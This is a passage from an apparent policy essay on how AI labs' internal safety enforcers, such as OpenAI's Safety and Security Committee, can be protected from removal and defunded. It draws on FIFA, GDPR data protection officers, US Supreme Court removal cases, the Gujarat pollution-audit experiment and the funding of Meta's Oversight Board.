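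Cook fared better than earlier officials largely because the courts had the power to keep her in office during her lawsuit. Earlier officials had won their cases and gained little. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. Humphrey was already dead, and the suit was for his back pay. Ninety years later Alvaro Bedoya sued over his own firing from the FTC but resigned before the case finished, and the court dismissed his claims. An AI lab can release several models in the time a lawsuit takes, so an enforcer who wins after two years may win too late to protect the mission.

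### Removal by the body under investigation: FIFA in 2017

FIFA, the governing body of world football, created independent ethics and governance posts while trying to recover from a series of corruption scandals. Its congress of national associations filled the posts by election, but its ruling Council nominated the candidates. In May 2017 the Council declined to renominate Cornel Borbély and Hans-Joachim Eckert, who headed the two halves of the ethics committee, or Miguel Maduro, who chaired the governance committee.

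Two months earlier, Maduro's committee had stopped Vitaly Mutko, then a Russian deputy prime minister, from seeking re-election to the Council, on the ground that a serving minister was not politically neutral. Maduro later told a committee of British MPs that FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, had pressed him to let Mutko stand. Three members of the governance committee resigned after Maduro left. Borbély and Eckert said that several hundred ethics cases were pending when they lost their posts.

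FIFA replied that the new appointees were distinguished experts who better reflected the game's geographic and gender diversity. Eckert's successor, Vassilios Skouris, was a former president of the European Union's Court of Justice and does not seem like a compliant insider. The replacements may therefore have been as independent as their predecessors, but they also knew that a committee chair who blocked a member of the Council had been replaced.

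No rule about grounds for dismissal, notice or review could have helped, because legally FIFA had dismissed nobody. The year before, its congress had temporarily given the Council power to dismiss members of the independent committees, and Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit and compliance committee, had resigned in protest. The Council did not need that power in the end, because it could wait for the members' terms to expire. Protection against removal therefore does little without a rule on renewal.

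### An enforcer on the payroll

Some enforcers are employees of the firm they oversee. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises the firm and monitors its compliance. Under Article 38(3), the firm may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The article also requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management.

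The article prohibits only one reason for dismissal. An employer who wants to get rid of a difficult officer can cite a reorganization, and the officer then has to show the real reason. German law closes much of this gap. A firm that is legally required to have an officer can end the officer's employment only for just cause, meaning something serious enough to justify firing an employee without notice.

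The German engineering company Leistritz appointed an in-house lawyer as its data protection officer in February 2018 and gave her notice that July, explaining that it was moving its legal and data protection work to outside providers. German labor courts found this insufficient grounds for dismissing her. Leistritz argued that the German rule went beyond what EU law allowed, and the country's highest labor court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

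In *Leistritz v LH* (2022), the court held that a member state may protect officers even against dismissals unrelated to their work. But that protection must not prevent a firm from dismissing an officer who no longer has the professional qualities the job requires or who fails to carry out its tasks. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the court applied the same reasoning to officers with conflicts of interest.

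The data protection officer's protection against dismissal is a reasonable model for an embedded assessor or a lab's own head of safety. It puts the burden of proof on the employer, it sends disputes to an ordinary court, and in Germany the employment continues if the dismissal was invalid. But a bad assessor who kept the job and could veto model releases could do much more damage than a bad data protection officer, who can warn management and contact the regulator but cannot order the firm to stop.

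### The constitutional case against protected officials

The US Supreme Court was reducing federal officials' protection from removal while European law was extending such protection. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court struck down a double layer of protection, in which both the members of an audit regulator and the commissioners who supervised them could be removed only for cause. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down protection for an agency's single director.

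The Supreme Court went further in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the same day as the Cook ruling. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, without alleging any of the faults the statute lists as grounds for removal. The Court held, six to three, that limiting removal to those grounds was unconstitutional, and it overruled the 1935 decision.

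Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and must act through other people. Voters hold the president responsible for what these people do, which Roberts argued is fair only if the president can dismiss them. He concluded that because the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules and takes companies to court, the president must be able to remove its members at will.

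The dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Whether lower-ranking officials will keep their removal protection remains open. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first district court to consider the question after the ruling upheld that protection.

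Most of this concerns only state power. A lab's trustees get their powers from the lab's own charter and contracts, so the constitutional clause on executive power doesn't apply to them. The democratic step in the argument also fails, because the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit cannot vote out its chief executive the way voters can replace a president who fires good regulators. A lab that dismisses its own enforcer is more like a company firing the FTC commissioner who is investigating it than a president firing a subordinate.

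Other parts of Roberts's reasoning apply fully to a private guardian, including his point about blame. He drew on Alexander Hamilton's argument that shared power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a lab released a dangerous model after its managers, board and safety committee had each relied on the others to object, outsiders would struggle to know whom to hold responsible.

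Roberts also argued that agencies protected from the president become more dependent on Congress, and so remain subject to politics. Similarly, a trustee whom the lab cannot remove may depend more on fellow trustees, donors or a future employer.

The situations in the two older cases can also arise in private organizations. If trustees could dismiss a company's directors only for cause, and a court could dismiss the trustees only for cause, then anyone who wanted to remove a bad director over the trustees' objections would have to prove that keeping the director was itself misconduct by the trustees. A single protected guardian is also riskier than a protected committee member, because a committee can outvote a mistaken member without removing anyone.

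### Abolishing, shrinking or emptying the office

Removal rules protect the person who holds an office, but a lab can instead change or abolish the office. In 2016 DeepMind, the Google-owned AI lab, set up an Independent Review Panel to scrutinize its health business. That business was building an app called Streams with British hospitals and faced criticism over its use of patient records. The panel published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, it urged DeepMind to clarify its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and warned that DeepMind might exert excessive monopoly power.

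In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel came to an end. A spokesperson said the panel was a structure for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. That may have been the real reason, but the panel ended just as its questions about Google became most pressing. Even ten-year terms and the strictest protection against removal would have made no difference, because they protect members from being removed, not the panel from being closed.

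A lab can prevent this by attaching oversight to an activity, so that the oversight continues when another unit takes over the work. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General has a similar clause. Its rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions covers the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "or any successor committee", so replacing the SSC with a new committee would not remove the obligation.

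Congress also has indirect ways to control agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can abolish an agency, give its powers to another, or require a quorum (a minimum number of members for any decision) and then refuse to confirm new members. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, needs three members to decide cases. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left it with two, and apart from her brief court-ordered returns, it could not decide cases for most of that year.

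Whether an empty seat helps a lab depends on what happens when the enforcer does nothing. If a model cannot be released until a committee approves it, a committee without a quorum blocks the release, and the lab will hurry to fill the seats. If the release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the lab gains from every vacancy. The long vacancy among the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects was like the second case, because it left the trust without a majority on the board and did not slow the company.

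### Who can remove the chair of OpenAI's safety committee?

The California memorandum names Zico Kolter as the SSC's chair and keeps the chair off the company's board. It gives him no fixed term, lists no grounds for removing him and provides no hearing or appeal.

The memorandum protects the SSC's powers a little. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But the memorandum sets no minimum period, so a day might be enough, and it does not require the attorney general's consent. By contrast, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice, with all material facts, before it agrees to move either headquarters out of California. The 21-day requirement also covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission and a reduction of the Foundation's special voting rights, but not changes to the SSC.

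Replacing the chair would probably not trigger even the weaker duty, since a new chair would have the same authority as the old one. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Kolter is not a party to the memorandum, so the attorney general would have to bring the case and argue that the replacement violated the memorandum or the directors' duty to the mission.

A term or a list of grounds for removal could still appear in the Foundation's bylaws, or in the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's powers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described that resolution as non-public and urged OpenAI to release it. A protective bylaw would help only somewhat, because a nonprofit's board can usually amend its bylaws, and amending them is not on the 21-day list either.

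| Enforcer | Who decides | Grounds | Notice | Reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | President | None required | 30 days, with reasons, to Congress | Federal court | No reinstatement; back pay undecided in July 2026 |
| Federal Reserve governor | President | "Cause", only partly defined | Charges and a chance to answer | Federal court | May stay in office during the case |
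| German data protection officer | Employer | Just cause | Written, with reasons on request | Labor court | Employment continues |
| FIFA committee chairs, 2017 | FIFA's Council, by not nominating them | None required | None required | None | None |
| SSC chair, under the memorandum | Not stated; by default, the Foundation's board | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Without a special rule, a Delaware board can generally change who sits on and leads its own committees. The Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, would therefore decide whether to remove Kolter. This arrangement is worryingly similar to FIFA's.

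Kolter does have some practical protection. Only he and Paul Christiano currently qualify to be chair, so the board would have to choose Christiano or recruit someone new. Dismissing Kolter soon after the committee had asked for a delay would also look terrible, but only if outsiders learned why he left.

The obvious fix would be to let only directors without a seat at the company vote on removing the chair. For now, that would leave Christiano as the only voter, since Kolter could hardly vote on his own removal. The Foundation would need several more such directors before the rule made sense. Extending the 21-day notice to the chair's removal would be easier and would give the attorney general time to ask questions while Kolter was still in office.

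Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets stockholders, as well as the Foundation, remove the directors with two seats from the company's board. Stockholders need a two-thirds vote and can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if each share carried one vote and the Foundation was opposed, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, about 78% would be enough. The danger is modest for now, because stockholders could not choose the replacements and a dismissed director would keep the Foundation seat.

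### When the grounds are too narrow

A list of grounds for removal can fail to cover a protected enforcer who turns out to be bad at the job. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, members of the audit regulator could lose their posts only for willfully breaking certain laws, willfully abusing their authority, or failing without reasonable justification to enforce the rules. Roberts remarked that a member could not be removed for cheating on their taxes, and that Congress had borrowed the standard from laws on private bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange.

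An AI lab's enforcer is more likely to be incompetent than to commit tax fraud. A trustee who could follow a safety evaluation in 2024 may not understand one in 2027. "Misconduct" as a ground for removal doesn't cover this, and "neglect" covers a trustee who skips meetings but perhaps not one who attends them all and understands little. The usual American formula of inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance is broader. Jane Manners and Lev Menand argued in *The Three Permissions* (2021) that this formula historically let a president remove officials for poor performance, though not for disagreeing about policy.

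Broader grounds are easier to abuse. In Cook's case, the government wanted "cause" to include any concern about an official's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and rejected Cook's much narrower definition as too stringent. Any lab could call an enforcer who keeps blocking releases incompetent, and might sincerely believe it.

Who decides whether the grounds are met may therefore matter more than how broad they are. The European Court of Human Rights can dismiss one of its judges only if two-thirds of the other judges agree that the judge no longer meets the conditions of office. At the European Central Bank, the bank's governing bodies can seek the removal of an executive board member, but only the EU's Court of Justice can order it. A lab could safely allow removal for incompetence if the decision were made by someone who gains nothing from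 the dismissal. It could also reduce the room for argument by writing down in advance what the job requires, such as attendance, training and deadlines for decisions.

A rule against suspending or removing officials on unproven charges will sometimes keep a guilty one in office, even when a good reviewer applies it. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office suspended the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery. EU law protects national central bank governors from removal except for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post, and in 2019 the Court of Justice annulled the suspension because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery, and he appealed.

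If only the lab can start a removal, it will bring cases against strict enforcers but not captured ones, because it has no reason to complain about an enforcer who approves everything. Letting fellow enforcers or an attorney general start the process would correct that bias.

A narrow list of grounds for removal does more harm when terms are long, because an unfit enforcer may stay until the term ends. If an enforcer becomes unfit at a random point in a five-year term, the average wait is two and a half years, compared with six months for a one-year term. Long terms therefore need a workable way to remove an enforcer for incompetence, while very short terms can largely do without one, provided that whoever controls renewal is willing to refuse it.

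## Who should pay an enforcer and employ its staff?

A lab that cannot dismiss an enforcer may still be able to stop funding the enforcer's work. Trustees with ten-year terms and strong protection against removal can do little if the lab cuts the budget for their lawyers and analysts, and they know this before they cast a vote the lab would dislike. The threat of a budget cut therefore adds to $B$ in the condition for capture, just as the threat of removal does. The size of the threat depends on who can cut the budget and how soon a cut would hamper the trustees' work.

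| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment by the lab | The lab | At the next budget, so within a year |
| Fixed sum under a contract | The lab, by not renewing or by breaking the contract | When the contract ends, or at once if the enforcer cannot afford to sue |
| Irrevocable trust | Nobody can take back what is in it, but the lab can refuse to add more | When the fund runs out |
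| Levy pooled across labs | Whoever sets the levy | Usually at the next yearly levy |
| Public money | The legislature or the government | Usually at the next budget, sometimes sooner |
| Philanthropy | The donor | When the grant ends, often after one to three years |

A yearly payment gives the lab much the same influence over the enforcer as a yearly reappointment. A five-year contract removes that influence at first, but by the fifth year the enforcer is negotiating its next contract with the company it oversees. A rolling contract would avoid this. If the lab committed money each year for the fifth year ahead, the enforcer would always have at least four years of committed funding.

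Pooling a levy across labs weakens each lab's threat to withhold funding. If five labs pay equal shares, one that stops paying removes only a fifth of the budget, though a lab that paid 60% would have most of the influence of a sole payer. The levy also has to be compulsory, or a lab could leave after a harsh finding. Since 2002, American law has required public companies to pay a fee that funds the audit regulator involved in the *Free Enterprise Fund* case. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves that regulator's budget every year and can reduce it. AI labs under a similar levy could still lobby together for a small budget, since light oversight would suit them all.

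A publicly funded enforcer depends on politicians instead of the lab. The British government pays for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, so no lab can cut the institute's budget, but a minister who wants a lab to build data centers in Britain could. Donors can have ties to labs too. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

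### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should pay comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid its own private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

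Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

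Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, and that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges took their own readings at plants in the old system and found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance less often at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

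Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average readings at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a few plants in the old system had very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

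The experiment cannot isolate the effect of central payment, because every plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and re-checks together. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so another change that year could explain the rise.

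Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even under central pay. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher pay and go on inventing readings. A lab that sends an assessor's fee through a third party but still picks the assessor has copied only part of the reform. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent the false reports, which is a reason not to rely on rotation alone.

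The full set of Gujarat reforms would be harder to set up for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few groups can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Two teams measuring the same chimney should also get similar numbers, while two competent groups may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Re-checks would therefore work best on narrower claims, such as how often a model completes a given set of hacking tasks. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

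### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then Facebook, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and pays for it through a trust. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the company initially committed $130 million, which it expected to last about six years. Each year the Board submits a budget to the trustees, who approve it and release the money.

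The trust gives the Oversight Board real protection. Meta cannot take back money it has contributed, and the Board says the trust can spend that money only on funding, managing and overseeing the Board's work. Meta does not employ the Board's staff, who work for a company that the trust owns, according to the Board's *How We Are Governed*.

But Lawfare reported that Facebook had selected all six individual trustees who control the Oversight Board's money, alongside a corporate trustee, Brown Brothers Harriman. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* warned that the trustees and the company kept authority over the budget and over who joins or leaves the Board.

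Meta has added money to its Oversight Board several times. In 2022 it committed $150 million over three years (Axios, *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board*, 2022). It later committed another $13 million to fund the board until 2028 (*Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, a Reuters report published by CNA).

| Announced | Sum | Period it was meant to cover | Average per year |
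|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years | About $22 million |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years | $50 million |
| 2024 | At least $90 million | Three years | At least $30 million |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Top-up to secure operations through 2028 | Not comparable |

The second commitment came less than three years after the first, so either the Board was costing more than Facebook had expected or Meta chose to pay early.

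Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said Meta had reduced the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had also told members it might stop paying after 2028, and staff were expecting more layoffs. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

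In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza presented the May top-up as a renewed commitment. At the minimum yearly rate that Meta promised in 2024, $13 million would last about five months.

A fund that is running down creates the same problem as reappointment. Until 2028, whenever the Oversight Board rules against Meta, it will probably also be hoping that Meta keeps funding it. No public evidence shows that this has softened a ruling, and Platformer attributes the possible end of funding to shifting priorities and budget pressures. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticized Meta for "hastily" ending its US fact-checking program, which is some evidence of independence, but this was before the reported cuts.

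Meta can also reduce the Board's work without cutting its funding. In 2022 it withdrew a request for the Board's guidance on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, and Platformer's sources said Meta had recently been referring fewer cases. An AI lab could do the same to an enforcer that can review only what the lab submits.

### How long a lump sum lasts

Suppose a lab gives an enforcer a lump sum $L$, the enforcer spends $C$ at the end of each year, and the remaining money earns a return of $r$ after inflation. If $rL$ is less than $C$, the fund lasts

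$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-rL/C)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years. With no return it lasts $L/C$ years. If $rL$ is at least $C$, the return covers the spending and the fund never runs out, so a permanent endowment has to be at least $C/r$. At a 4% real payout, that is 25 times the yearly budget.

| Yearly budget | $130 million lasts, with no return | $130 million lasts, with a 4% real return | Permanent endowment at 4% |
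|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million | 5.9 years | 6.9 years | $550 million |
| $30 million | 4.3 years | 4.9 years | $750 million |
| $50 million | 2.6 years | 2.8 years | $1.25 billion |

Meta's first three commitments to the Oversight Board total at least $370 million. If Meta had paid all of it into the trust at the start, the trust could have spent about $15 million a year forever, half the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024. Meta could have funded a permanent organization about half the size of the fairly large one it funded for several years.

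These figures assume steady returns. A fund that loses a third of its value in its first year may run out of money even if its average return over the long run is fine. A careful designer would therefore start with more money or let the budget fall after bad years.

An oversight office for an AI lab need not cost as much as the Oversight Board. Twenty analysts at an assumed $500,000 each, including computing and overheads, would cost $10 million a year and need a permanent endowment of $250 million. The OpenAI Foundation can clearly afford this, since Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion in September 2026, about 800 times the endowment.

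### Why part-time enforcers need their own staff

Enforcers also need staff who can work out what the lab is doing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of part-time board members. If its five members each spent eight hours a week on it, their combined time would equal one full-time job.

The Hugging Face incident shows how little time the committee has. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one a minute would take about 1,170 hours, which is 29 weeks of the whole committee's time, or three weeks for ten full-time analysts. The committee wouldn't need to read every message, but someone has to choose which ones matter. If the committee has no analysts, the company's management will choose.

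Even the Oversight Board, which began by reviewing individual posts, was to have a director, case managers and people to help with legal work, research and communications, according to Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019).

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has a strong right to resources. Under OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that includes, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision, which is a power few enforcers have over their own budgets. The company also cannot end the support agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

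The nonprofit does not seem to have used this right much for oversight. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. The support agreement is not public, so the SSC may be getting help that outsiders cannot see.

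A lawyer in the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing any. But his answer leaves out the oversight role that the memorandum gives the nonprofit. A board that thinks of the nonprofit as a grantmaker may see little need to hire safety analysts.

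Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the SSC another expert but no staff. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published the following month, still questioned whether the committee had enough resources, but it relied on Not For Private Gain's earlier criticism and offered no new evidence about hiring.

It also matters who employs the analysts. The memorandum mentions access to the company's own employees, who know its systems well and can start immediately. But an engineer lent to the SSC for six months will return to a manager whose project the committee may have delayed. The SSC would do better with a small permanent staff that the nonprofit hires and pays, and a right to question the company's engineers.

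The same problem affects training and legal advice. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. A committee considering whether to halt a release needs legal advice from someone who does not also represent the company.

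The memorandum has a better arrangement for the attorney general, who may hire experts of their choice to review major transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. The nonprofit has to pay the experts' reasonable cost regardless of what they conclude. However, the arrangement covers only these transactions, so the nonprofit wouldn't have to pay under it for an expert to examine a dangerous model before its release.

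### The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation's shares, worth about $130 billion in October 2025, are an unusually secure source of money. The company's management cannot cut this funding, and the Foundation can sell some shares when it needs cash. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

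The drawback is that the enforcer's wealth rises and falls with the company's. If delaying a model reduced the value of the shares by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion at the September 2026 valuation. In March, it said it planned to spend at least half that over the following year. Its directors would not lose this money personally, but they might sincerely care about the medical research it could have paid for. So $B$ can be large even for a director who would never take a bribe.

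Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant in particular could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. A tenfold increase in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year. The warrant also rewards risk-taking, because the Foundation gets extra shares if the company does extremely well but loses nothing more if it collapses.

The Foundation's shares do give it some financial reason to be careful, though less than its mission requires. It is likely to hold them for a long time, so it would lose money if a catastrophe ruined the company. But the worst accidents could harm people far beyond OpenAI, and the share price would reflect only the company's part of the loss.

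The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling a small part of its stake and putting the proceeds into a separate, diversified fund for the SSC. A $250 million fund would require selling about an eighth of one percent of the stake. The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of stock, so selling ordinary shares would not affect it. Selling most of its ordinary shares would be riskier, because other stockholders could then more easily reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors.

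### What outside assessors accept from labs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has said on its website that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has also disclosed that companies have given it free access to models and computing credits to run them. Its policy prevents a lab from threatening METR's salaries directly, but a lab could still withdraw its credits overnight. If an assessor spends $20 million a year of donors' money and uses $5 million of credits from one lab, that lab supplies a fifth of its resources.

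Credits are also hard to avoid. An assessor that bought all its computing at full price could afford fewer tests, and the lab would still control access to its unreleased models. An assessor could reduce its dependence by publishing the value of its credits and getting labs to commit them several years in advance.

Some evaluators do take money, such as Irregular, a commercial security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. When a lab chooses and pays a company like this, the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system, though a well-known evaluator has a reputation to lose, and the lab may want to find its model's weaknesses before attackers do. The evaluator's incentive to please the lab is probably strongest when the result will decide whether the lab may release a model.

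### When secure money protects a bad enforcer

An enforcer with a guaranteed income does not have to persuade anyone that its work is worth the cost. It can overpay its staff, spend years on risks that no longer matter, or drift towards research that its members enjoy more than reviewing releases. A lab that funds the enforcer year by year can stop this by withholding money, but it can also withhold money to punish an enforcer for doing its job well.

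Americans have long disagreed about this trade-off. Most federal agencies need new money from Congress every year. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to oversee lenders, it let the Bureau take its money from the Federal Reserve instead. The director decides how much the Bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap originally set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses and adjusted for inflation.

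Payday lenders' trade groups argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement violated Congress's constitutional control over spending. The Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies the source and purpose of the money. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the arrangement let a powerful agency escape an important check by elected legislators.

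The Bureau's own leadership was the next to threaten its funding. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because its balance of about $712 million was excessive. That July, Congress lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department claimed that the Bureau could not lawfully take any money while the Federal Reserve was running losses. A federal judge rejected the claim in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

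Congress had protected the Bureau from yearly budget votes but not from a director who did not want to spend the money. OpenAI's nonprofit has the same weakness, because its right to resources is useless if its directors, most of whom also serve the company, never ask for oversight staff. A fixed minimum budget for the SSC would help, particularly if the committee's chair could spend it without the full board's approval.

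Such a minimum could still leave room to punish waste. For example, the SSC might be guaranteed 70% of its normal budget, while an outside reviewer with no stake in the company decided on the other 30% every three years. The reviewer could shrink a wasteful committee but not close it, and a lab that influenced the reviewer would gain much less than one that controlled the whole budget.

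## What does a duty to give reasons achieve?

An enforcer with a secure position, its own money and good analysts can still approve a dangerous model, and outsiders will see only that the release went ahead. A duty to give reasons makes someone explain a particular decision to people who took no part in it. The decision triggers the duty, so nobody can leave out an awkward case, as they might in a yearly report.

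A duty to give reasons can fall on different people. An enforcer might have to explain its rulings, such as why it allowed or blocked a model's release. A lab might have to explain why it rejects an enforcer's recommendation. Whoever removes an enforcer might have to explain why, as US presidents must when they dismiss inspectors general, and an enforcer who leaves might have to explain why they left. A lab could adopt any of these duties without the others.

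### How a stated reason can be tested

A specific reason is useful because others can check whether it is true. If a safety committee says it approved a model because outside testers found no serious hacking ability, the testers can say whether that is what they found. Nobody can contradict a committee that says only that it was satisfied.

Courts can check whether an official's stated reason is the real one. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents from the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his own department had looked for another agency to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back, and the government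 dropped the question. Ross might well have won if he had given his real reason, since the Court also held that the law allowed him to ask about citizenship.

American courts generally judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't defend the decision later with new ones. A private lab faces no such review unless a contract, a charter or an attorney general provides it.

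Reasons become more useful as they accumulate, because critics can compare them across decisions. If a committee delayed one model because it failed a test, then released another that failed the same test, it would have to explain why it treated them differently.

A duty to give reasons works only if the enforcer has to explain approvals as well as refusals. A captured enforcer mostly approves things, so a duty that covered only refusals would miss most of what it did wrong. It would also make refusing more work than approving, which would discourage a part-time committee from refusing.

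The duty fails when nobody can test the reason or nobody can act if it is inadequate. When President Trump dismissed the inspectors general, senators and a judge could see that his two-sentence email did not meet the legal requirements, but the officials were not reinstated.

### Meta's replies to its Oversight Board

Meta has the longest record of answering a private overseer in writing. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta can reject the board's wider recommendations, but it has promised to respond publicly to each one within 60 days.

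The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the Board's own count of what had happened to its recommendations as of August 18, 2025. The Board asks Meta for proof that it has carried out a recommendation, rather than taking Meta's word for it.

| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
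| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

Meta's own summary is much more favorable. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company said it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The dates differ by a few months, but most of the gap comes from what each side counts, since Meta's figure includes promises only to explore a recommendation. The Board's headline figure of 74% is also generous, because it includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does.

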